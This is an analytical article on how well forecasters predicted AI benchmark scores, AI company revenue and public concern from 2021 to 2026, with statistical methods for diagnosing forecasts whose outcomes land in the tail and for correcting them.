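|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes |
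| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | no answer (category dropped) |

The first two rises happened within a few months. The third is doubtful. OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the weapons question as ambiguous because the new system tracked that risk differently. Epoch AI's later table lists it as a yes.

That decision largely determines how good the forecasts look. With all three answers, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. Without the weapons question, they score 0.14. Even if all three count, these probabilities imply about a 12% chance of three rises, assuming independence. The questions also concern OpenAI's decisions about its products as much as what those products could do.

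The largest error was on revenue. The median respondent expected the annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The organisers' outdated starting figure explains part of the error, but revenue grew almost fivefold even from the corrected figure, and many respondents had written that they expected it to double or triple.

A result can be twice the median without being a tail miss. Forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) answered the same question, and their median in early 2025 was nearly identical at $15.7 billion. But their middle 50% ran from $8.7 billion to $29.8 billion, and they gave a 15% chance that the total would exceed $40 billion. The outcome fell at about the 76th percentile. Only seven people had contributed, so this doesn't show that Metaculus forecasters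 knew better. By August 2025, their estimate had risen to $29.9 billion.

Respondents overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, up from under 0.5%, but the result was 0.625%. Here too, the error looks ordinary against a full distribution. In December 2024, traders in Manifold's play-money prediction market *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most* gave a 49% chance to 1% or less and a 31% chance to 0.5% or less, so the outcome fell between their 31st and 49th percentiles.

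Good forecasters didn't all make the same mistakes. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was about as far off as everyone else's. Raising her benchmark forecasts because of the MATH episode would have made most of them less accurate.

### Seven outcomes and 906 intervals

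Respondents could add an 80% interval to each of the seven numerical forecasts.

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

The average over the seven questions is about 77%, which looks good next to the 2 out of 16 in Dillon's set. (The OSWorld figure may still refer to the result before Epoch AI revised it.)

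Of the 906 intervals, 702 contained the result, but the intervals covered only seven outcomes, so they were not independent tests. Coverage rates varied a lot between questions, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from 67% to 87%. This range is compatible with good calibration, clear overconfidence or slight underconfidence. An analyst who treated the intervals as independent might report mild overconfidence, because a calibrated group would then do this badly only about 3% of the time.

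A different set of seven questions could easily have given a different result. If revenue had only tripled, coverage on that question would probably have been much higher, even with the same forecasts. The seven outcomes also shared causes, since better models raised scores on all five benchmarks and presumably helped sell subscriptions.

Between 35% and 39% of the people who answered each question gave intervals, and they may not have been typical. They may have been the respondents most comfortable with probabilities, so we can infer little from their good coverage about how uncertain the others were.

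The medians suggest that most of the forecasts that missed on revenue and Cybench were too low, and most of those that missed on public concern were too high. As in the Metaculus tournament, the 2025 forecasters overestimated something outside the laboratory. But their worst underestimate was of an economic measure, a type that the tournament's forecasters had slightly overestimated.

### The 2026 edition

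The next edition of the survey closed on 25 January 2026. AI Futures Project and AI Digest asked about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. The questions won't resolve until the year ends, but traders on Manifold have been forecasting several of them. Their prices give full distributions, but they are separate from the survey's results.

One question is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single score. In March, prices on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 172. Cotra had forecast 169 in January, when the top score was 154 and rising by about 15.5 points a year. By September, the top score was 167, according to Epoch AI. At the January rate, it would reach about 171 or 172 in another three or four months, so both forecasts look close so far.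 If Epoch changes how it calculates the index, the organisers may adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous.

A second question is how fast AI systems are progressing on long software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every six months or slightly longer. In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* expected a doubling time of just under four months and gave only about a 5% chance that it would exceed seven months.

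Most traders expected Americans to be negative about AI. In April, Manifold's market *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* implied about an 85% chance that more people would see mainly drawbacks than mainly benefits, and the median forecast was a gap of around 14 percentage points.

Cotra published percentiles for several of her own forecasts, which makes them easier to judge than a list of medians.

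| Measure at the end of 2026 | Level in January | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest METR time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 15 h | 24 h | about 40 h |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |

She gave up on the first forecast within weeks. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. But her new guess isn't a measured outcome, and there may never be a reliable measurement. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is wider than the range between the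 20th and 80th percentiles of her first forecast. METR's test had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time.

Her revenue forecast may also turn out low, although she allowed for a wide range. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing about 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If their combined revenue grew at the slower rate all year, it would reach $104 billion, close to her median. At the faster rate, it would reach $305 billion, close to her 80th percentile. The total will also depend on accounting, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue while OpenAI counts only its share, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*.

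In January, Cotra also named five easier tasks and five harder ones. She gave AI systems about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one, so she expected five successes. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her mid-August count, made with the help of two AI models. AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and they could probably produce a simple story game. She also thought they had met the harder mathematics target "in spirit" by proving new results, though they had perhaps not written a publishable paper unaided. Nobody had documented an AI system organising a child's birthday party, and AI systems seemed far from organising a wedding.

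She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of successes alone doesn't support this. If each task's chance of success stayed the same from month to month until it succeeded, her January probabilities implied between three and four successes by mid-August. There were two clear successes, one probable and one arguable, which is about what she forecast. Her conclusion must rest on how easily AI systems passed some of the targets, especially in mathematics, which a list of yes-or-no results doesn't record.

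## Finding out why an outcome landed in the tail

Percentiles show how often outcomes surprised a forecaster, but not what she got wrong. To find that out, an analyst needs other evidence, such as the settings of the forecasting tool, the figures the organisers supplied, the date of each forecast and the reasons people gave at the time.

An analyst should first confirm the outcome and the aggregate forecast, since an error in either can create a miss. Then, for each possible cause, she estimates what the forecast would have been without it. If the outcome falls inside the revised 90% interval, that cause could explain the miss on its own, but if the outcome is still in the tail, something else was wrong as well. Reasons that forecasters wrote down before the outcome deserve more weight than reasons they offered afterwards, because it's easy to find an excuse for a bad forecast.

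### Tools that make forecasts too narrow

If a tool limits how wide forecasts can be, many will sit exactly at the limit, and some forecasters will probably complain. Lifland complained about Hypermind's software in 2021, before any results were in. He found its limits arbitrary, wanted to make all his forecasts much wider, and asked readers to look mostly at his medians.

He later estimated a 40% chance that a more flexible tool would have saved his MMLU forecast and a 10% chance that it would have saved his MATH forecast. A rough calculation supports this. For the result to fall exactly at the 95th percentile, a bell curve centered on the crowd's median would need a standard deviation of 6.3 points on MMLU (10.4 / 1.645) and 22.9 points on MATH (37.6 / 1.645). The MMLU figure is plausible, but the MATH figure would put a 29% chance on a score below zero, so hardly anyone would have drawn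 that curve, even without a cap.

Lifland had also expected slower progress than the crowd on both benchmarks. A cap on width can't explain a median that is too low.

### Old numbers and old forecasts

The AI Digest survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting figure for AI companies' revenue, but the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The effect on the forecasts depends on how people used the starting figure. If they reached the median forecast of $16 billion by expecting 3.4-fold growth during 2025, the correct starting figure would have raised it to $21.8 billion and removed about 40% of the error.

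The $4.7 billion starting figure relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Someone who knew this may have expected 3.4-fold growth over 16 months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Applying that annual rate to the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $16 billion again, so the outdated number explains none of that person's error. Epoch AI calculates that even threefold growth, the top of the range that many respondents had written down, gives only $19.2 billion from the correct start. Most of the error therefore came from underestimating growth.

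Respondents might also have confused annualized revenue (the current rate, scaled up to a year) with total revenue for 2025, which would be lower. Of the 33 written explanations Epoch read, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two to the full year, and 22 were unclear. Lifland pointed out that the confusion would rarely have mattered, because the starting figure was annualized and anyone who multiplied it would get an annualized answer.

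Forecasts can also be out of date. To test for this, the analyst recalculates the aggregate using only forecasts made after the last major news. On FrontierMath, forecasts made before o3 were too low and those made after it were slightly too high, so age explains the low ones. Dropping old forecasts doesn't always help. Some respondents to the SWE-bench Verified question reasoned from a record of 55% because the organisers didn't update that figure until several weeks after the survey opened. But the median forecast was already too high, so excluding these respondents would probably have made it less accurate.

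Forecasters can also become less accurate as they update. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no obvious common cause for the biggest misses in the tournament, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned. In one case from his notes, early forecasts of an image classification index were close to the eventual 120.9, but they fell as months passed without a better result. The final median was 115.5, and the outcome landed at the 96th percentile.

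On MATH, the starting score of 6.9% was up to date but may still have misled people. It came from a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and nobody had reported a result using the methods that later worked well. After Minerva, one forecaster who had bet against rapid AI progress downloaded the problems and found that many only required putting numbers into a formula. Until then, he had relied on other people's descriptions of the test as very hard. To detect this cause, an analyst can check how much effort went into the existing record and read a random sample of the problems.

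### One method that moves several benchmarks

When several outcomes land in the tail together, the analyst should list the system and method behind each result, because a single method can raise scores on several benchmarks. Minerva's majority voting is an example. For each MATH problem, the largest version of Minerva wrote 64 solutions, and a program chose the most common final answer. This works because correct solutions reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to give different answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the method on four sets of problems.

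| Test | One solution | Majority vote | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 33.6% | 50.3% | 16.7 |
| OCWCourses (university-level science and mathematics) | 17.6% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| GSM8k (school arithmetic problems) | 58.8% | 78.5% | 19.7 |
| Science and mathematics part of MMLU | 63.9% | 75.0% | 11.1 |

Someone who forecast all four in 2021 without foreseeing voting would have been too low on all of them for the same reason.

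Neither voting nor model size alone fully explains the miss on MATH. Minerva scored 33.6% without voting, and the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 25.4% with voting and 14.1% without it. That last score is slightly above Hypermind's median forecast of 12.7%, so the forecasters had roughly predicted what a small model with better training data could do in a single attempt, but missed the combined effect of size and voting.

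Minerva also does not explain the MMLU miss in the same year, because Chinchilla had set that record. Both misses resulted from the rapid improvement of language models, but not from the same method.

### What laboratories will report

A forecast of the best published score depends on what AI systems can do and on whether anyone publishes the results. Suppose a forecaster is sure that some system will reach 80% on Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark, by the end of the year, but thinks there is only a 40% chance that any company will report it. Otherwise, she expects the published record to stay at 45%. Her median forecast is then 45%, even though she expects a system to reach 80%. If a company reports 82%, her mistake was about whether the result would be published.

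Forecasters' written reasons are the only way to find out why an outcome landed in the tail. Epoch found that many of the few dozen people who explained their Cybench forecasts thought companies would avoid reporting high scores. Others hadn't extended the existing trend and said the tasks looked hard, so that assumption is only part of the explanation.

The analyst can also check whether the same assumption caused errors elsewhere. OpenAI had a similar incentive not to raise any of its risk ratings, yet the median respondent expected rises for cybersecurity and autonomy but not for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Epoch therefore looked for a cause specific to weapons. OpenAI's "high" level required a model either to help an expert develop a new kind of threat or to give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that the first would be hard. They didn't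 expect models to manage the second either, but GPT-5.2 seems to have done so. (Whether that question should have resolved at all is disputed.)

### Measuring the jump on MATH

Scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a point near either end often represents more progress than a point in the middle. Log-odds allow for this:

*log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))*

Here *p* is the share of problems solved. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each doubling of the ratio of right to wrong answers adds about 0.69.

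| MATH result | Score | Log-odds | Gain since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in 2021 | 6.9% | −2.60 | |
| Median forecast for June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 | 0.67 |
| Minerva, one solution | 33.6% | −0.68 | 1.92 |
| Minerva, majority vote | 50.3% | 0.01 | 2.61 |

The forecasters expected the ratio of right to wrong answers to double, but it rose almost 14-fold. The actual gain was 7.5 times the expected gain in percentage points and 3.9 times in log-odds. Voting alone added 0.69 in log-odds, slightly more than the forecasters had expected from all improvements together.

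Changing the scale doesn't change the outcome's percentile in a given forecast, but it can change which forecasts look reasonable. The bell curve that needed a 29% chance of negative scores looks much better in log-odds, where a curve with the same median and a 95th percentile of 50.3% gives no probability to impossible scores. It puts 28% below the existing record, and since the best score can't fall, a forecaster can treat that as the chance that nobody beats the record in time.

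That 28% isn't absurd. In 2022, Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress over the next year at 12%. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* counts six language models that had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, there is an 18% chance of none in a given year. He combined this with a guessed 33% chance of no major paper on mathematics specifically, then reached 12% by allowing for a link between the two events and for new models not being tested on MATH.

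Log-odds need an adjustment on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, guessing earns 25%, so the analyst should first subtract what guessing would achieve.

### What earlier benchmarks suggested

A forecaster who looks only at a benchmark's own short history may not allow for a jump. To test for this, the analyst compares the forecast with what happened on similar benchmarks before the forecast date.

In his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland admits this mistake on both MATH and MMLU. He hadn't given enough weight to how quickly scores rise on new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, AI systems passed human performance in about a year and a half. He had also underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 attracted them to language models.

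Owain Evans, an AI researcher, offered a closer precedent. The best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Adding the same gain to the 2021 record on MATH gives about 47%, close to Minerva's 50.3%.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Evans chose LAMBADA after seeing the MATH result. People remember benchmarks with dramatic jumps, but many others barely moved. On WikiSQL, which tests turning questions into database queries, Metaculus forecasters expected the record to rise from 87.8% to 91.6% by February 2023, but it didn't rise at all. Evans also thought, acknowledging his hindsight, that a score of 80% on MATH should have had more than a 5% chance. That score would require a gain of about 4 in log-odds, far more than the gain on LAMBADA.

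A fairer test would be to take every language benchmark that was less than a year old and had a best score below 10%, then count how many gained at least 2.5 in log-odds over the following year. If one in ten did, a careful forecaster would have put 47% near her 90th percentile, and Minerva's score would have been only mildly surprising. If one in fifty did, a good forecast could still have had 50.3% in its tail. Lifland said he hadn't seen a thorough analysis of this kind.

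In his 2022 forecast, Steinhardt used a chart from a 2021 paper to predict a slowdown after Minerva. The chart showed scores on several benchmarks rising sharply at first and then slowing, so it was also some evidence, before the contest, that scores on MATH would jump early.

### Luck, bias or overconfidence

Even after finding a cause, the analyst needs to look at the forecaster's results on other questions to judge whether that cause will produce more misses. Suppose she initially gives the forecaster a 60% chance of being calibrated, a 20% chance of being biased one standard deviation too low, and a 20% chance of being overconfident, with distributions half the correct width. A calibrated forecaster has a 5% chance of a miss in each tail, a biased one has a 26% chance in the upper tail and 0.4% in the lower, and an overconfident one has a 21% chance in each. The table shows how her initial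 probabilities should change if the questions are independent.

| Evidence | Calibrated | Biased (too low) | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| One upper tail miss | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| Then a second upper miss | 6% | 57% | 37% |
| Or then a lower miss | 14% | 2% | 84% |
| Or then an outcome inside the 90% interval | 30% | 43% | 27% |

One lower miss nearly rules out this kind of bias, but overconfidence is still quite likely after a second upper miss. The starting percentages are invented, and different ones would change the results, but the kinds of evidence would rank similarly in how much they help.

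Lifland repeatedly underestimated later waves of COVID-19 because he assumed that immunity would make the pandemic fade. This one wrong assumption biased many forecasts in the same direction. He was also often surprised by the outcomes of his numerical forecasts on Metaculus, but these covered many different subjects, which suggests that his distributions were too narrow. He considered adding a broad, low-probability component to each forecast to allow for causes he hadn't thought of.

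The Metaculus tournament shows why the analyst should compare reasons as well as results. Of its 32 resolved benchmark questions, 14 had outcomes above the 80th percentile, where a calibrated forecaster would expect about six. Of its 17 questions about publication counts, 15 had outcomes below the median, five of them below the 5th percentile. Prieto attributes several of the benchmark misses to forecasters expecting the existing record to stand. On object detection, half of the forecast's probability lay between 57.3 and 57.6, and a paper published about a month after the question closed raised the record to 58.7. On the number of language-processing papers, forecasters expected exponential growth to continue, and it slowed. In both cases they relied too heavily on the recent past, which made the first forecast too low and the second too high.

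Sometimes the analyst finds no good explanation. Epoch was puzzled that scores on SWE-bench Verified reached only 80.9% when the median respondent had expected 88%. It doubted that flawed problems were responsible, since earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10% and models had together solved 87% of the problems. It suggested that the shortfall might be due to chance and that forecasters shouldn't change much in response.

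That judgement now looks doubtful. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes a February 2026 audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Flawed tests may therefore explain much of the shortfall.

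### Checking the written reasons

An outcome can land in the tail even when most of the reasoning behind the forecast was sound. To find out what went wrong, the analyst breaks the forecast into its parts and compares each with what happened. Steinhardt did this for his June 2023 forecast on MATH. The first column of figures comes from *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, and the second from his rough estimates a year later.

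| Source of improvement on MATH | Expected gain in points | Estimated actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways of choosing among solutions | 8, possibly up to 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More training data overall | not considered | 2 |

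He hadn't expected all of these to happen, so his median for the total was 21 points rather than the sum of the column. The actual gain was 19.3 points, very close to that median. (His estimates of the parts add up to only 18.)

His total was about right partly because his errors on the parts cancelled out. The two improvements he had expected to help most either had no effect on the official result or lowered it, while larger models and better reasoning helped more than he had expected. He had also overlooked the effect of training larger models on more data. The reasoning gain came from the fine-tuning on written-out solutions. He hadn't considered this step, and the researchers had intended it only to make solutions easier to check.

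These comparisons are uncertain because OpenAI published few details of how it trained GPT-4, but they give the analyst something specific to test next time. If Steinhardt had recorded only his median, the analyst would have seen a successful forecast and no reason to look for the omission.

Written reasons are just as useful when a forecast is too high. Epoch's reviewer had expected AI systems to score well above 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and considered even 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a system that solved most of both would score close to 75%. The result was 40.7%. He concluded that the difficulty labels didn't separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't, partly because a system could sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem without a full argument. He also thought he had overreacted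 to o3's sudden improvement, the opposite of the mistake forecasters had made on MATH four years earlier.

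## Using expert forecasts after a tail miss

After a tail miss, anyone who relies on the forecaster has to decide whether to use her next percentiles as stated, correct them or ask somebody else. Forecasters can adjust too little or too much after a surprising result. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were still far too low a year after their first miss, while Epoch AI's reviewer expected too much on FrontierMath because he had overreacted to o3.

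### How far one miss should move trust

Suppose a calibrated forecaster has upper tail misses on 5% of questions and an overconfident one on 20%. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular forecaster is overconfident after she misses once:

*odds after = odds before × (0.20 / 0.05)*

A reader who started with even odds that the forecaster is overconfident should now put the odds at 4 to 1, or an 80% probability. This result depends heavily on the starting odds.

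| Chance of overconfidence before the miss | After one upper tail miss | Chance that the next outcome is above her 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 17% |
| 80% | 94% | 19% |

The last column is the useful one for planning. Someone who started with even odds should treat her stated 95th percentile as roughly an 83rd percentile.

The 20% is an assumption, and milder overconfidence would be harder to detect. If overconfident forecasters missed high only 10% of the time, one miss would raise the probability that a forecaster is overconfident from 50% to 67%. Each outcome below the 95th percentile is weak evidence that the forecaster is calibrated, because both kinds of forecaster usually get such outcomes. At the 20% rate, about eight of them offset one miss.

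A second miss on an unrelated question would raise the 80% to 94%. If the two questions have a correlation of 0.3 on the bell curve, the figure rises to 90%, and at 0.8 it rises only to 84%. If the same cause made the second miss inevitable, the figure stays at 80%. This happened with Hypermind's 2021 forecast of the MATH score for June 2023, which was bound to be too low once Minerva had passed it. The second MMLU miss deserves more weight because the forecasters made new forecasts after seeing the first.

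### How far to shift or widen

Shifting a distribution corrects bias and widening it corrects overconfidence, but the analyst needs to know how far to go. She can convert each outcome percentile *u* into a normal score, which is the matching position on a bell curve:

*z = Φ⁻¹(u)*

An outcome at the median scores 0, one at the 84th percentile scores 1, and one at the 95th scores 1.645. A calibrated forecaster's scores average 0 over many questions and have a standard deviation of 1. If they average *b* and have a standard deviation of *k*, the correction for a forecast with standard deviation *s* is

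*new median = old median + b × s*

*new standard deviation = k × s*

If the published figures from the 2022 tournament are upper-tail probabilities, the superforecasters' results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad convert to z-scores of about 1.3, 1.5, 0.8 and 2.0. Their average is 1.4 and their standard deviation is only 0.5. If these four results are representative, the superforecasters needed to shift their AI forecasts upwards much more than they needed to widen them. The domain experts' z-scores average 0.75, so the experts needed a shift about half as large.

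The next table applies several corrections to an invented benchmark-score forecast that has a median of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Correction | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 60% | 76% |
| Shift by 1.4 standard deviations | 58% | 74% | 90% |
| Shift by 0.5 standard deviations | 49% | 65% | 81% |
| Widen by half | 35% | 60% | 85% |

The full shift raises the 5th percentile almost to the old median. If the forecaster had merely been unlucky in 2022, her new forecast would now be badly biased in the other direction. Widening leaves the median alone and does less damage if the diagnosis is wrong, but it can't remove a bias. (For scores close to 100%, the analyst should make either correction in log-odds, or part of the distribution will end up above the maximum.)

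Four results are too few to estimate the size of the shift precisely. If the questions were independent and the widths were right, the 95% interval for the shift would be 0.4 to 2.4 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be almost zero to about 2.8. The correct width is just as uncertain. With the same correlation, it might have been anywhere from a third of the stated width to twice it. Related results tend to land close together, so the small spread of the four scores is weak evidence that the distributions were wide enough.

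It isn't even certain that forecasts should be shifted rather than widened. A forecaster whose only fault was overly narrow distributions would still see all four outcomes land above her medians 6% of the time if the outcomes were independent, or 14% if they had a correlation of 0.3.

A cautious analyst would therefore apply only part of the shift. Suppose that, before seeing the results, she thought forecasters' biases averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 0.5. With a correlation of 0.3, the average of four normal scores has a variance of (1 + 3 × 0.3) / 4, or 0.475. The share of the observed shift to apply is

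*0.5² / (0.5² + 0.475) = 0.34*

which gives about 0.5 standard deviations instead of 1.4. An analyst who thought large biases were common would apply more.

She should also limit the upward shift to similar questions. The same superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, and forecasters in the 2019 Metaculus tournament were too low on benchmarks but too high on computing and publications. Shifting every forecast upward would have made many of those forecasts worse.

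Results from a broader range of questions support widening the forecasts. In Charles Dillon's set of numerical AI questions on Metaculus, only 2 of 16 outcomes fell within the middle half of the forecast. Of the other 14, eight showed faster progress than expected and six showed slower. Taken literally, and assuming bell curves, these results imply that the forecasts should have been about four times as wide. But with so few questions, the right factor could be as low as 1.3, even if the questions were independent.

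Sometimes intervals are clearly too narrow before any outcome is known. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) describes asking his readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On one question, about the share of human contestants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer would fall inside more than half of them. An interval of 0 to 100 would have been certain to contain the answer. Carlini found the same overconfidence on the other questions, both among people who expected rapid change and among people who expected little. This evidence supports widening forecasters' intervals but gives no reason to shift them, and hindsight can't explain it.

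### Recalibration and conformal intervals

With a longer record, the analyst can recalibrate the forecasts by correcting each percentile separately instead of assuming a bell curve. Suppose a forecaster has answered 100 questions and 88 outcomes fell at or below her stated 95th percentile. The analyst then treats her stated 95th percentile as the 88th. If 95 outcomes fell at or below her stated 99th percentile, the analyst treats that value as the 95th.

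Someone who corrects expert forecasts after a tail miss should choose the correction using one set of questions and test it on another, preferably a later one. Any flexible correction will look good on the questions used to fit it. If the correction doesn't improve a proper score on the held-out questions, they should drop it.

Recalibration also depends on future questions resembling past ones. On the 32 benchmark questions in the 2019 tournament, 14 outcomes landed above the forecasts' 80th percentiles. An analyst recalibrating from these results would have treated the stated 80th percentile as about the 56th and raised later benchmark forecasts. That would have helped with MATH in 2022. But it would have made the AI Digest survey's forecasts for 2025 worse, by raising the medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, which were almost exactly right, and the median for SWE-bench Verified, which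 was already too high.

Builders of AI forecasting systems use similar corrections. Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that searches the news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event and then applies statistical calibration to counter the biases of language models. For yes-or-no questions, a common method is Platt scaling, which changes a stated probability *p* to *p′* by

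*log-odds(p′) = a × log-odds(p) + b*

Here *b* shifts every forecast in the same direction, and *a* moves them all towards 50% if it is below 1 or away from 50% if it is above 1. Both numbers come from past questions. People who build forecasting systems can run them on hundreds of questions, while a panel of experts may have only a handful that resolve each year.

Conformal prediction builds an interval from past errors rather than from the forecaster's own percentiles. To get a 95% upper bound from *n* past questions, the analyst sorts the errors (outcome minus forecast) from smallest to largest and adds the *k*-th to the new forecast, where *k* is 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. The outcome will stay at or below this bound at least 95% of the time, provided the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that its error is as likely as any of theirs to be the largest, the second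 largest and so on.

With 19 past questions, the 95% bound uses the largest error. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n*, so the method can't give a finite 95% bound. The tournament's four AI results could support at most an 80% bound.

Of the five benchmark results in the AI Digest survey, the most extreme was Cybench, where the score rose 1.74 times as much as the median forecaster expected. If a sixth benchmark were exchangeable with those five, its gain would have at least a five-in-six chance of being no more than 1.74 times the expected gain. If its score were 40% now and the median forecast were 60%, the bound would be about 75%.

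But on MATH in 2022, the gain was 7.5 times what the forecasters expected, so a bound drawn from 2025 would have been far too low for a year like that. The five benchmarks also all measured progress in the same year. A sixth benchmark from 2025 might be exchangeable with them, but one from 2026 depends on a different year's models, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Overcorrecting after o3

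Forecasters on FrontierMath responded strongly to the surprise of the o3 announcement and overshot. Epoch AI describes their median forecast as about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. These figures are probably percentage points, because a median 30% below the actual result of 40.7% in relative terms would have been 28.5%, and Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% exceeded the earlier median.

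On that reading, the median moved from about 11% to about 51%, when a move of 30 points would have been enough. The respondents overcorrected by a third. (They were mostly different people, so this compares two groups rather than tracking anyone's change of mind.)

Forecasters overcorrected after o3, but ignoring it would have been a larger mistake. The error fell from 30 points in the earlier forecasts to 10 in the later ones.

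The starting score may also have caused part of the overshoot. The 24% came from OpenAI, whereas Epoch's own tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%. Respondents who forecast 51% expected a gain of 27 points, and the same gain from 18.7% gives about 46%, which removes half of the error. Multiplying 18.7% by the same growth factor instead gives about 40%. To avoid overcorrecting, an analyst should first check whether the surprising result came from the same kind of evaluation as the one that will settle the question.

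Large corrections can also fail when the original forecasts had little bias. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, only one outcome fell outside the 90% intervals in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't. This miss was in the opposite direction from the one on MATH. Levermore found that moving all the researchers' dates earlier by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened their score.

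More recent forecasts suggest that experts corrected too little. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP members forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median forecast of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase over the earlier record was more than four-fifths of what the median expert expected by the end of the year, and it came less than three weeks after the survey opened.

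The outcome hasn't passed either median on those figures, so it isn't a miss yet. But the median expert's forecast implied that the record would double about every seven months, slightly slower than the long-run trend in METR's better-known 50% measure. These forecasters had apparently not overcorrected after several years of fast progress on benchmarks.

### Whose forecasts to use

After a miss, some people switch to different forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI results. That is an argument for preferring experts on benchmarks, but any group that expected faster progress would have looked better on those four questions, whatever its reasons. The experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology, and in late 2025 the median expert in LEAP greatly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro.

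The groups' positions have since changed. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Forecasting Research Institute researchers asked both groups to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Over nine months, the average superforecaster's rating rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the average expert's rose from 7.86 to 8.06. A rule of always preferring experts because they expect more progress would already be out of date on some questions.

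Pooling the two groups' forecasts avoids having to choose between them. On the tournament's upper-tail reading, an equal-weight average of their probabilities would have put the first three outcomes at about the 85th, 84th and 68th percentiles. The fourth would have been at 94.6, just below the 95th-percentile cutoff, so the pool would have had no tail misses. Its average normal score would have been 1.0, which still points to a bias.

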